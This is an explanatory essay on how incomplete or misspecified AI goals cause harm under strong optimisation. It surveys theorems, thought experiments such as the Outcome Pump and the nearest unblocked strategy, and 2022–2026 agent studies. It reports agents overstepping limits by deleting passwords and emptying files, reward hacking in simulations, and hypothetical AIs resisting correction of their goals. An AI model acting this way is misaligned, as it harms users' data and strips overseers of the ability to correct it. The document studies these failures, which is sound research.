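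A value function is catastrophic if optimising it drives average human value to its lowest possible level as k grows, whatever the optimiser and the starting probabilities. In the paper's first setting, the number of states is finite, all values lie between 0 and 1, and the researchers can guarantee that the agent's value function differs from people's on at most a fraction β of the states. If people give no state a value of 1 and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic value function can satisfy this guarantee whenever β is large enough to allow one wrong state, which means at least 1 divided by the number of states. Cross and colleagues construct such a function by copying people's values and changing only the worst state's value, to 1.

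One example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value sending both trains straight on at 0.9, and the two ways of turning only one train at 0.7 and 0.4. If both trains turn, they crash, which people value at 0. The agent's value function matches people's values for the first three configurations but gives the crash 1.0.

With n two-way switches there are 2ⁿ configurations. Twenty switches have 1,048,576, so even a guarantee of no more than one error per million configurations would let a catastrophic value function through. To see what optimisation power does on a railway of this size, suppose that half the configurations are worth 0.9 and half 0.4, apart from one crash worth 0 that the agent values at 1.0. (These figures are invented.) A Boltzmann optimiser that starts with all configurations equally likely gives the following results:

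| Optimisation power k | Two switches: chance of a crash | Two switches: average human value | Twenty switches: chance of a crash | Twenty switches: average human value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.0001% | 0.65 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.0005% | 0.90 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.03% | 0.90 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0.00 | 4% | 0.86 |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 0.00 | 99.9% | 0.00 |

On the large railway, the error hardly matters until k is near 100. Before that, stronger search helps people, because it moves probability from the poorer half of the configurations to the better half. The extra configurations also protect people for a while, since a single error is harder to find among a million states than among four. But more options also make the researchers' task harder, because they have to be right about many more states to make sure there isn't even one bad one.

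People with less exacting standards are safer. If they consider some states perfect, and their values have at least three levels, a catastrophic function must assign the wrong value to every perfect state as well as the bad one. With 1,000 perfect configurations on the large railway, that would take 1,001 errors. But an agent with fewer errors can still cause a crash. If it assigns 1.0 to both the crash and a perfect configuration, the outcome depends on how it breaks the tie.

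### A spike too thin for the test

Cross and colleagues reach a more pessimistic result for continuous worlds, in which a state is a point described by n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of a fixed set of atoms in a box. Both value functions vary continuously and run from 0 to 1. The researchers sample states from some probability density and can guarantee that the probability of the two functions differing by more than α is below β. However small α and β are, some catastrophic value function meets this guarantee.

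The proof starts from people's value function and adds a thin spike at the point people value least, so that the agent values that point at 1. Small adjustments elsewhere ensure that the agent values no other point as highly. The spike can always be made thin enough to keep the probability of sampling it below β, but a sufficiently powerful optimiser concentrates on its tip. In a world with many dimensions, the spike need not be very thin in any one of them, because a region that spans a tenth of the range in each of ten dimensions takes up only one ten-billionth of the whole.

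This failure comes from how the test treats rare errors. Suppose instead that the researchers could guarantee a difference of at most α at every point. The agent could then overrate its own favourite by at most α and underrate the people's favourite by at most α, so people would lose at most 2α if it chose its own, however hard it optimised. There is no such limit when errors are only rare or only small on average, and ordinary testing on samples provides evidence about frequencies and averages.

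### Every attribute present, at the wrong weight

In the theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, harm came from attributes missing from the proxy, but Cross and colleagues show that a proxy can cause harm even when it includes every attribute people care about. Their "tradeoff proxy" rises whenever any of these attributes rises, but it may trade one attribute for another at a different rate than people would.

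For example, suppose people's value is 2a + b, the proxy is a + 2b, and a and b can add up to at most 10, with neither below 0. The agent maximizes the proxy by producing ten units of b, which are worth 10 to people, although ten units of a would be worth 20. A smaller mistake in the weights might do no harm, because with a proxy of 1.1a + b the agent would still choose ten units of a.

The general result uses the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. When the set of possible states is bounded, each point on this frontier is the single highest-scoring state under some tradeoff proxy. The worst such proxy therefore leads to the frontier point that people like least. In the paper's restaurant example, an agent's objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but under some weighting the agent sacrifices satisfaction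 completely and buys the cheapest ingredients.

Mentioning every attribute still gives people some protection, because the agent will not waste anything they value. The agent can drive human value to its lowest possible level only if the set of possible states has an unusual shape, which Cross and colleagues call "not terribly natural". But the result shows that listing every attribute of the restaurant would not fully specify the goal.

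### More plans, more extreme plans and unfamiliar plans

Yudkowsky calls a related problem edge instantiation. As the discussion site LessWrong describes it, the highest-scoring solution to a goal tends to lie at an edge of the space of solutions and to look weirdly extreme to people. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. If the score counts faces, the search shrinks them to the physical minimum so that more will fit.

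A planner that looks only for a good enough plan can also choose a harmful one. An example on LessWrong describes an agent that has to fill a cauldron and accepts any plan with more than a 99.9 per cent chance of success. Adding four buckets of water and shutting down would qualify, but so would flooding the room. If an earlier step in the agent's reasoning ranks the flood above other plans, the final step would accept it.

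Yudkowsky argues in "AGI Ruin", published by MIRI, that a powerful AI "searches parts of the option space we don't", so people cannot foresee all its options. He adds that greater intelligence opens up new options, and that problems which never appeared in a weaker system may appear in a stronger one, or return after an earlier fix.

This claim combines several effects that call for different responses. If the surgery planner compares a million staff rotas instead of a hundred, it has more plans of a familiar kind. As long as their errors are independent and light-tailed, the best-of-a-million calculation applies and the larger search helps.

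Suppose the planner can now lengthen the surgeons' working day. Going from eight hours to nine shortens the wait and probably does little harm. At twenty hours the recorded wait is shorter still, but exhausted surgeons make mistakes that the criterion does not count. The planner can reach this more extreme plan by changing one variable and comparing only a few values. People can often respond by limiting that variable, since they know which one it is.

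Starting the waiting-time clock six weeks later is a different kind of plan from a rota, not an extreme version of one, so the board can't use its experience with rotas to judge how wrong the score might be. Even a planner with only two options could find an unfamiliar plan like this. A limit on working hours would not prevent it, because nobody thought of the clock's start as something the planner could change.

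The case for worrying about superintelligence therefore rests more on how extreme and unfamiliar the plans are than on how many there are. A system far more capable than its users would almost certainly find options they had missed, some of them useful. Yudkowsky's point implies harm only if the criteria also give the new options wrong scores, by enough for bad plans to outscore the good ones.

### How likely are errors of the dangerous kind?

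Cross and colleagues acknowledge proving only that catastrophic value functions exist. They call the function with the spike "not particularly natural" and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to suit people well. Estimating the risk would require a probability for each value function that training might produce. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, so an obvious approach is to give simpler functions higher probabilities. But measures of simplicity depend on the language used to describe the functions, and a suitable choice of language can make the probability of any given function as large or as small as one likes.

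In *Counting Arguments and AI*, the blogger SE Gyges objects more generally to arguments that rely on the size of a space of possibilities. Evolution could find working proteins, even though nearly all possible proteins fail, because it keeps what works and because working proteins resemble one another. Creationists overlook this when they argue that evolution could not have found them. Gyges sees the same mistake in arguments that nearly all possible minds would be hostile to humans. Developers train AI systems on human data, usually for human purposes, and build each system on earlier ones they can study, rather than drawing minds at random. Gyges accepts that careless developers could still produce something very dangerous, but denies that the number of possible minds makes this inevitable.

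A trained value function's errors on the 2²⁰ railway configurations are not independent, so the configurations are not 2²⁰ separate chances of disaster. If the function has learned that trains should not meet, it will probably give low values to thousands of crashes at once, including many that nobody tested.

But the objection applies less well to the planner's own choice. Developers may not draw value functions at random, and a planner does not draw plans at random either. It searches for high scores, so it can pick a bad plan that would almost never come up by chance. Errors can also be broader when they follow a pattern. A reward model that has learned to favour length will overrate a whole class of long answers, which a search can find much more easily than a thin spike.

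Part of Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on counting. He says that training can correct an AI's wrong beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it does not correct criteria that match what people want on every tested case and go wrong elsewhere. Gyges considers this a better argument but still a counting argument, because Yudkowsky also appeals to the "unbounded degrees of freedom" in choosing a goal. The point about missing feedback does not need that phrase, though, and its strength depends on how much the untested cases differ from the tested ones.

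Gyges also doubts that things would suddenly go wrong if developers took small steps from systems they understand. The large railway gives this some support. At k = 100, one run in 25 ends in a crash, which anyone who kept records would notice. But a developer who went straight from k = 50 to k = 200 would have no useful warning, because at k = 50 an average of about 3,500 runs would pass before the first crash.

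### Real systems are imperfect optimisers

Nobody can build a machine with the unlimited optimisation power that the theorems assume. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that even training an AI system never fully achieves the training objective. They call the common belief that it does the "objective satisfaction assumption", and identify three sources of error. A model of limited size cannot represent every possible solution, finite training data only approximates the real world, and the training algorithm stops before it finds the best model available. The assumption would hold only if all three errors were zero, and in practice none of them is.

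Maier and colleagues treat imperfect training as a second gap between what developers want and what they get, on top of any fault in the stated objective. Even a flawless objective would not close this gap, because the system might learn a different one. They therefore see imperfect training as a further problem, although it may also avert a disaster by keeping the system from reaching the maximum of its proxy.

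Training errors can leave a system with slightly wrong criteria without making it any worse at searching for plans that meet them. For example, a chess program that scores positions slightly inaccurately may still look many moves ahead. A system's flaws therefore protect people much better when they weaken its search than when they make its scoring inaccurate.

Maier and colleagues also argue, more speculatively, that strong Goodhart, in which further optimisation makes things worse, is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They rely on results for particular families of distributions. One of these, from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), is that score and value become negatively correlated among the top scores when errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's. Maier and colleagues reason that errors can grow along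 any of the many dimensions a proxy leaves free, so a light tail is unlikely. They also say that nobody can measure the tail, because that would require the true goal in mathematical form. This makes their claim about the default as hard to establish as to refute, and the little direct evidence from reward models suggests light tails.

Their claim that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance is better supported, and it is why they call for a principled limit on optimisation. Cross and colleagues also favour limiting it, for instance with quantilizers, which choose at random from the better actions instead of taking the single best. The large railway shows why it would be hard for developers to set such a limit from past performance. Average human value rises from 0.65 at k = 0 to 0.90 at k = 10 and is still 0.90 at k = 50, so developers could not tell from those averages how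 much further they could safely go.

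## Can the missing criteria be written down one by one?

Developers who can't tell how far to limit a planner's search might try to repair its goal instead, adding a criterion or prohibition whenever they notice that a plan would damage something people value. This works well enough for a route finder, because a driver who has ruled out ferries and toll roads has little left to specify.

### The Outcome Pump

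In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that such repairs would never end for a powerful enough machine, even one with no mind. His hypothetical Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also set a different probability of a reset for each outcome. If heads has a 99 per cent chance of a reset and tails a 1 per cent chance, a fair coin will come up tails 99 times out of 100.

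A man in a wheelchair owns one of these devices, and his elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The Pump doesn't accept English, so he identifies her body with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If he had also made a reset almost certain whenever the building's materials spread over too large a volume, she would instead have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck.

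The Pump multiplies each outcome's ordinary probability by its chance of escaping a reset. Suppose, to use invented figures, that firefighters would normally save the mother in 10 per cent of cases and the gas main would explode in 0.1 per cent. If both outcomes escaped a reset equally often, a rescue would be 100 times as likely as an explosion. But if the explosion throws her so far that it is 1,000 times as likely as a rescue to escape a reset, the explosion becomes ten times as likely as the rescue. Asking only that she be outside would have been much safer than asking for distance, but it would still have allowed the fall.

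One of Yudkowsky's two claims is that people do not consider plans they would reject. Someone asked to get a woman out of a fire might refuse but would not think of blowing up the building, so the request seems safer than it is. He cites some early biologists who expected selection for small populations to make individuals restrain their breeding. When researchers imposed this selection in a laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. The biologists had thought only of solutions they would have used themselves. Anyone who writes prohibitions by imagining bad plans is prone to miss some for the same reason.

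His other claim is that a wish patched case by case turns into a "giant lookup table" of every judgement its author would make. The son has no ready-made rule against blowing up burning buildings. He foresees that his mother would die, and he doesn't want that. The patch records his verdict on the explosion but not his reason for it, so the next fatal plan needs a patch of its own. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". (In a 2024 note he stressed that the story concerns how complex human values are, not whether an AI could understand them.)

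### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how a prohibition can lead to another bad plan. Suppose plan X scores highest and developers add a penalty to exclude it. Every plan the penalty doesn't cover keeps its old score, so the planner now picks whichever of those plans scored highest before. That plan is often a close variant of X, because close variants tend to share the feature that gave X its high score.

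Suppose the hospital board forbids the surgery planner to turn away anyone on the waiting list. The planner can then delay the two very ill patients' referrals so they never join the list. If the board then covers referrals, the planner can transfer both patients to another city. Each plan gives the same average wait of 10 weeks. The next plan to score best need not be a variant of these, since the planner could also count waits from a later date.

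Arbital's main example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes, organises files and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, its option space grows, and the programmers respond to each new plan before the AI can carry it out:

| The AI's plan | The programmers' response |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | Subtract 100 points if the AI gives humans heroin |
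| Give people cocaine | Add penalties for the other prohibited drugs |
| Develop a new drug that is not on the list | Penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| Build a separate machine to administer heroin | Extend the penalty to machines in general |
| Pay humans to administer heroin | Extend it to humans, with an exception for the better parts of psychiatric hospitals |
| Advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily | Penalise AIs that persuade people to use drugs |
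| Alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates | None, because the AI can now prevent changes to its goal |

Before the last plan, the AI goes back to helping with the rubbish and all seems well, as it did at first for the sponsor in Bostrom's example. The broader prohibitions also need exceptions, as the psychiatric hospitals show, and programmers must define the boundary of each exception correctly. Even a prohibition with perfect boundaries may fail if its penalty is too small, because the AI will still give people heroin whenever it gains more than the 100 points it loses.

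According to Arbital, this pattern should appear only when the system searches for whatever satisfies its criterion, its options are too varied for people to check every plan similar to a forbidden one, and people lack an exact statement of what they value. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because anyone can check the other eight. Chess has far too many positions to check, but its rules define checkmate exactly, so programmers don't have to keep patching the definition of a win.

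Similarly, after legislators ban a profitable practice, businesses often switch to a similar one that barely complies with the law. Sellers of synthetic drugs, for instance, have responded to bans by slightly altering the forbidden molecule. According to Arbital, people who obey laws are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms, but the comparison shows that the pattern occurs outside thought experiments.

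In the page's comments, Christiano agreed with the reasoning but drew a different lesson. He thought any system that maximizes an explicit goal minus improvised penalties looked "totally doomed", and that sensible developers would work on other designs. Yudkowsky expected advanced agents to end up maximizing something over a rich set of options anyway. The mechanism is a strong argument against one method of building an AI, but how far it applies to AI in general depends on which of them is right.

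### Lists in AI planning

Researchers in AI planning met the same difficulty with much simpler machines. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, describe a software agent told to bring disk use below 90 per cent, which deletes irreplaceable files without backing them up. Their title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They gave users two kinds of instruction about a condition C:

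- *dont-disturb*(C) means that no step of a plan may make C false for anything of which it was true at the start. This overrides the goal, so the agent must refuse an order that it cannot carry out in any other way.
- *restore*(C) means that the plan may break C along the way but must make it true again by the end, wherever it was true at the start. The goal overrides this instruction.

For example, a user could tell the agent not to disturb the condition that every file either still exists or is on tape. Before adding a deletion to its plan, the agent checks the deletion's effects against that condition. If the file isn't on tape, the agent must copy it there first or find another way to free space. A user who wants files compressed again after a search can use *restore*.

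The method has two advantages. The comparison is quick, whereas an agent looking for the best plan under a full utility function might have to examine every plan. Also, no set of *dont-disturb* conditions can contradict itself, because they protect only what was true at the start.

But users still had to name every condition they cared about and decide whether it should override the goal. The agent's designers had to describe every change that each action could make, in terms that matched those conditions. Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the agent had complete information, that its actions had predictable effects and that nobody else was changing the world. They acknowledged that some changes cannot be undone and that some goals legitimately use things up. Making an omelette uses eggs, for example, and the user would have to specify how many the agent could use.

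*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) suggests that planning researchers mostly overlooked incomplete goals because they usually built each planning problem by hand for a specific task, often without the symbols needed to represent side effects. A planner with no symbol for oil on the road cannot predict an oil slick, and its user cannot forbid one. Planners that learn more general descriptions of the world will represent many more side effects, so their users will have more to rule out. Users still have to supply the prohibitions in newer work. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), for example, helps planners recognise early that a state will inevitably lead to a condition the user has forbidden.

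Language models can now write such lists. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) write in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that common-sense rules for robots, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove, are "hard to exhaustively enumerate". Their system edits ordinary photographs to add hazards, such as a chainsaw on a table, and writes rules to prevent accidents these could cause. A language model then looks for a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule and repeats this until it finds no more such situations. For example, Asimov's law against injuring humans might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the model adds a clause about minimising harm.

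Repeated amendments raised one rule list's agreement with the benchmark's answers from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. The best list reached 84.3 per cent, which still left about one judgement in six wrong, though newer models may do better. The test was also easier than one a planner would create, because the models judged instructions that the researchers gave them, whereas a planner would search for high-scoring actions that the rules failed to cover.

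After about ten rounds of amendment, the rules tended to become general and wordy. A general rule covers more cases but leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies it. "Minimise harm", for example, is useful only to a system that already has roughly the right idea of harm. Sermanet and colleagues note that short, general lists rely more on the underlying model being well-intentioned, and they found that long, prescriptive lists were more resilient when the model was hostile.

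### Why contracts stay incomplete

Economists study the same problem between people, when one person (the principal) hires another (the agent) to act for them. The ideal would be a complete contingent contract, which sets the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that people almost never manage to write one. "Deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" looks complete, but neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. They list several reasons for such gaps, most of which carry over to the surgery planner:

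| Why a contract leaves something out | A parallel gap in the surgery planner's goal |
|---|---|
| Nobody thought of it | Nobody expected the planner to change when the clock starts |
| Working it out and writing it down costs too much | The board doesn't rank every possible combination of delays |
| Nobody can describe or verify it well enough to enforce it | Staff may pressure patients into declining treatment |
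| The parties plan to renegotiate once they know more | The board intends to adjust the goal after a trial year |
| The parties leave it for a third party to decide | An ethics committee will rule on difficult cases |
| One side gains by not mentioning it | A planner might withhold information to keep the board from changing its goal |

Some of these gaps are deliberate, because people who expect to know more later may sensibly leave a question open. Adding a criterion can also make a contract worse, because agents shift their effort towards whatever is measured. For example, a bonus for test scores may lead to worse teaching than a fixed salary, because it rewards teachers for spending time on test practice instead of creative problem-solving. A board could do similar damage by adding its most easily measured criteria first.

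Incomplete contracts still work reasonably well because courts and social norms supply the missing terms, and both sides know this when they sign. Suppose a firm pays someone for each box she carries across a room, and a vase later appears in her path. She walks around it even though her contract doesn't mention vases. If she broke it, a court might make her pay for it, she might lose her job or her reputation, and she would probably feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no comparable reason to avoid the vase.

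Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider writing all these norms into the robot as impossible as writing a complete contract, because what the robot should do varies too much with the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the vase doesn't matter, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would rather have AI learn to predict which actions a community would condemn, and count that condemnation against those actions.

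The comparison is somewhat less reassuring for a superintelligent planner. A box carrier has roughly the same options as her employer, so the gaps in her contract expose the employer mostly to familiar kinds of harm. Courts also work partly by threatening penalties, which deter a worker who cares about money or reputation but not a planner whose score includes neither.

### Is there a shorter list?

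Arbital's *Complexity of value* makes the general claim behind Yudkowsky's story, that an AI which had to act well without further information from people would need a large amount of data in its goal. The measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. The page illustrates the claim with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, which includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, and adventure and novelty. A weak AI that cared only about happiness might give people a little more freedom to make them happier. A powerful one would have better ways to maximize happiness, such as producing huge numbers of blissful brains, so the goal needs to include freedom separately.

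The claim that values are complex is easier to defend than the claim that nobody can compress them. Arbital argues that almost no string of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990, so people should expect that attempts to reduce all value to a simple principle will fail. But that argument applies to random strings, and values are not random. English prose is not random either, and ordinary software compresses it considerably. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* itself grants that simple rules, such as a desire to survive, can summarise many human choices.

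The lookup table in Yudkowsky's story also exaggerates the length of the list. Suppose the value of an outcome of the fire depends on twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the mother lives, whether she is burned and whether the family dog survives. A table needs an entry for each of the 1,048,576 possible combinations. If every fact matters independently, twenty weights are enough. If pairs of facts can also matter in combination, another 190 numbers cover them.

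The son could have excluded both deaths by asking for his mother to be outside, alive and uninjured. He would still have had to define "alive" for a machine that doesn't understand English, and the wish would not have protected the neighbours. But criteria about results apply to many plans at once, including plans he never imagined, while a ban on explosions excludes only plans that involve one. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much stronger against lists of forbidden events than against lists of valued results.

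A short list might still be dangerous if it left out one essential item. Arbital suggests that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description of value might achieve none of that value rather than 95 per cent of it, for example if the missing part required someone to be conscious. LessWrong compares this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly. However, every digit of a phone number matters equally, and the items on Frankena's list probably do not. Most people would consider a future without consciousness worthless, while one without good reputations might merely be worse. These examples show that some omissions would be disastrous, but not that most would be.

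A limited task might need fewer criteria, but in the discussion under Arbital's page on task-directed AGI, Christiano doubted that it would be much easier to specify. He argued that the worst errors are often the easiest to recognise. For example, an AI needs no subtle understanding of human values to predict that its user would not give an order that leads to the user's death. Yudkowsky worried that strong optimisation would find a fatal proposal that the user would approve by mistake.

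But getting one person out of one building is also a limited task, and the wish failed because the Pump had so many ways to fulfil it. Restricting the means can shorten the list of criteria more reliably than choosing a modest goal. Arbital recommends listing the strategies an AI may use instead of those it may not. If the surgery planner may only hire qualified surgeons and pool waiting lists, the board has only two kinds of plan to think through, and the planner can't alter the clock. But the planner can also no longer propose a good idea that the board hadn't thought of.

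### When correction comes too late

People rarely get a set of rules right the first time, and they usually don't need to. If they can see and reverse their mistakes, the list of criteria never has to be complete. The board, for example, can run its planner for a month, discover that staff are delaying referrals, and change the goal. Most software and contracts improve this way.

The Outcome Pump has a safeguard of this kind, an Emergency Regret Button. The Pump makes a reset almost certain in any future where the user presses it, which should rule out outcomes that upset him enough to press it. After the explosion he reaches for the button, but a burning beam crushes him before he can press it. The safeguard penalises only button presses, so it still allows a future in which he is horrified but cannot press the button. Even if he had survived, his mother would already have been dead by the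 time he objected.

Correction can also fail because the system resists it. The programmers in the happiness example could add penalties only while the AI was too weak to stop them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare correction to renegotiating a contract, where the agent may have to be paid to accept new terms and the old terms determine how much. A powerful AI might similarly act to keep its existing reward. They suggest that an AI uncertain about its true reward might instead accept correction as information about that reward. However, this uncertainty has to be designed in before the first serious error.

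The risk also accumulates with repeated correction. Suppose each increase in a planner's abilities exposes one new gap in its goal, and people catch 99 per cent of these gaps before they cause permanent harm. Over 50 such increases, the chance of at least one permanent harm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. Most gaps would cause only delays that the board could put right if the planner arranged operating theatres, but if it could redesign the city's water supply, missing one gap might end people's chance to correct any others.

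## Do today's AI systems cause side effects their goals did not rule out?

AI agents built on language models now delete files, send email and change live servers on their users' behalf, so there is a growing record of what they damage along the way. To use this record as evidence about incomplete goals, one has to know what the users had told the agent. News reports tend to run three kinds of failure together:

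- **Unmentioned harm.** The agent does what the request asks and damages something the request never referred to, as the surgery planner does when it turns patients away.
- **A broken instruction.** The agent does something its users had ruled out. The surgery planner would do this if the board forbade it to change the clock and it changed the clock anyway.
- **Interference with the scoring.** The agent gets a good score by exploiting the way someone measures success. The surgery planner would do this if it altered the records from which the board works out the average.

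Only harms that the goal didn't mention bear directly on whether people can write a complete goal. When an agent breaks an instruction, the relevant criterion had already been stated, and adding more would not obviously have helped. When an agent interferes with its scoring, it shows that it can find a flaw in a measurement, but any further criteria would have to be measured too. These categories can overlap. Starting the clock later exploits the measurement, and it is also an unmentioned harm if nobody has forbidden it.

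### Early experiments with faulty scores

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether a faulty reward does more damage when the agent is more capable. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated environments, including one of road traffic. Some gave the right attributes the wrong weights, some measured the right concept by the wrong quantity, and some measured it over too small a domain. The researchers trained agents on each faulty reward and then scored them on the intended one. More capable agents, such as those with larger neural networks, often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the intended one.

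In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. Its reward was the average speed of all the cars, while the researchers cared about journey times. Small networks merged into the traffic, but larger ones stopped the car before it joined. Stopping can earn a higher reward, even though the car never arrives, because the other cars don't have to slow down for it. To use invented figures, if nine cars are doing 60 km/h and the tenth is stationary, the average is 54, but if the tenth merges and everyone slows to 50, the average is 50. The behaviour changed abruptly as the networks grew, so a developer who had tested only small ones would have had no warning.

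*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, tested learned scores instead of hand-written ones. A "gold-standard" reward model replaced human judges, and its score served as the true value of an answer, so the researchers could measure that value without asking people. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on data it had labelled. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

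With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept improving. For the best of n answers, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where α and β are constants and d measures how far the optimised behaviour has moved from the original. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. But d grows slowly with n, from about 2.4 for the best of 1,000 answers to 3.6 for the best of a million. If the peak came at 1,000 answers, choosing the best of a million would still keep about 78 per cent of the gain, and the gain would not disappear until n reached about 50 billion. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), other researchers have since found the same rise and fall in methods that use no separate reward model.

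Both experiments are examples of harm that the goal did not mention, because the agents produced what the score rewarded without breaking any rule or tampering with the scoring. Both also used artificial substitutes for what people want. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the "true" value was a score from another model.

### Finished work and damaged files

More recent experiments test the kind of agents that people use. In an example from *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a user wants a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines. The script must not add the same lines again if someone runs it twice. An agent met this condition by emptying the source file, which left nothing to add on a second run. The merged file was correct, but the user had never asked the agent to change the source file.

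Chen and colleagues gave four frontier agents 150 tasks of this sort. One hidden program checked whether the agent had done the work, and another checked for a specific harm. On average, the agents completed 95.1 per cent of the tasks, but only 37.0 per cent without causing the harm. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 44.7 per cent without causing it.

These figures are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers selected tasks that led to harm. A language model made small, innocent-looking changes to ordinary coding tasks, with up to five attempts per task, until a weaker agent both finished the work and did the harm. The first attempt succeeded in only 16 to 21 per cent of cases, depending on which model wrote the changes. Human reviewers checked 25 of the selected tasks and judged 21 valid, so some of the "harms" may be things a user would have expected. But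 the test counts only one harm per task and misses any other damage.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A typical request was to reply to a customer's email about an outage that an internal ticket also described. Some agents sent the reply and also commented on the ticket. Where the request was clear, 4.1 per cent of the runs that achieved the goal included a change nobody had authorised. This figure covers unauthorised changes whether or not they caused damage, and some users might have welcomed the extra comment.

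In Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Overeager Coding Agents*, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that holds some rubbish and the only copy of a set of production passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords. *SNARE* (2026) extended this work with scenarios built to draw out such behaviour, and found it in about a fifth of them. The reported rates differ widely, and much of the difference may come from how the researchers chose their tasks:

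| Study | How often agents went beyond the request | How the researchers chose the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *Task Success Is Not Enough*, clear requests only | 4.1% of runs that achieved the goal | Put a trap in each task, such as a related ticket |
| Qu and colleagues | 10.8% on average | Kept scenarios that could tell a cautious agent from a reckless one |
| *SNARE* | 19.5% of tasks | Adapted scenarios to draw out the behaviour |
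| Chen and colleagues | 58.2% of runs | Kept tasks on which weaker agents had already done the harm |

The studies also used different agents and definitions, so the table can't isolate the effect of selection. None of its rows estimates how often an ordinary request leads to harm. The studies do show that current agents can complete a harmless request correctly and still damage something the request didn't mention, and that a test of only the finished work would count this as a success.

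### Changing only the wording

Qu and colleagues tested whether completing requests reduces the harm, using 76 pairs of scenarios that were identical except that one in each pair included a passage stating what the user had authorised. They ran three models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Removing the passage raised the share of runs with an unauthorised action from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent for GLM-4.6, from 3.9 to 21.1 per cent for MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9 to 15.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

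Omitting the passage therefore caused much of the harm in these scenarios. The few oversteps that remained when it was included count as broken instructions. The effect may be much smaller elsewhere. When the researchers also varied other features, such as prompt style and the number of distracting files, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Even when the limits were not stated, agents stayed within them in about four out of five runs.

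In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the wording more finely. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 requests for jobs involved in running software systems, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a server. The correct action stayed the same, but some versions were vaguer about what to do or which object to do it to, and some moved the job to a shared system where mistakes would spread. The agents could act without asking permission, and they ran on smaller models than those in Chen and colleagues' test.

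Agents did worst when the request was vague about which object to act on. When they acted, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9 per cent of runs if the request named the object exactly, but in only 8.6 per cent if it used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several objects. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the same rate from 50.9 to 29.4 per cent. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would affect a shared system (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 per cent).

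Failing to say which branch to delete is a more ordinary omission than leaving out something people value, and a human assistant would also need to ask which branch was meant. But agents that guess just as readily when a mistake would spread as when it wouldn't are a poor safeguard against either kind of omission.

Agents also overstepped more where they had more freedom to act. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorised actions in 27.7 per cent of Qu and colleagues' main scenarios in Claude Code, but in only 1.1 per cent in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. It completed no fewer tasks in OpenHands. In Ji and colleagues' study, agents exceeded the scope of the job in 14 to 38 per cent of runs when the job concerned a single object, such as a branch or a build file. They did so in 60 per cent of runs when the job controlled deployments and traffic, because a change there affected much more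 than the named target. Both results fit the idea that a request can safely leave more out when the agent has fewer options.

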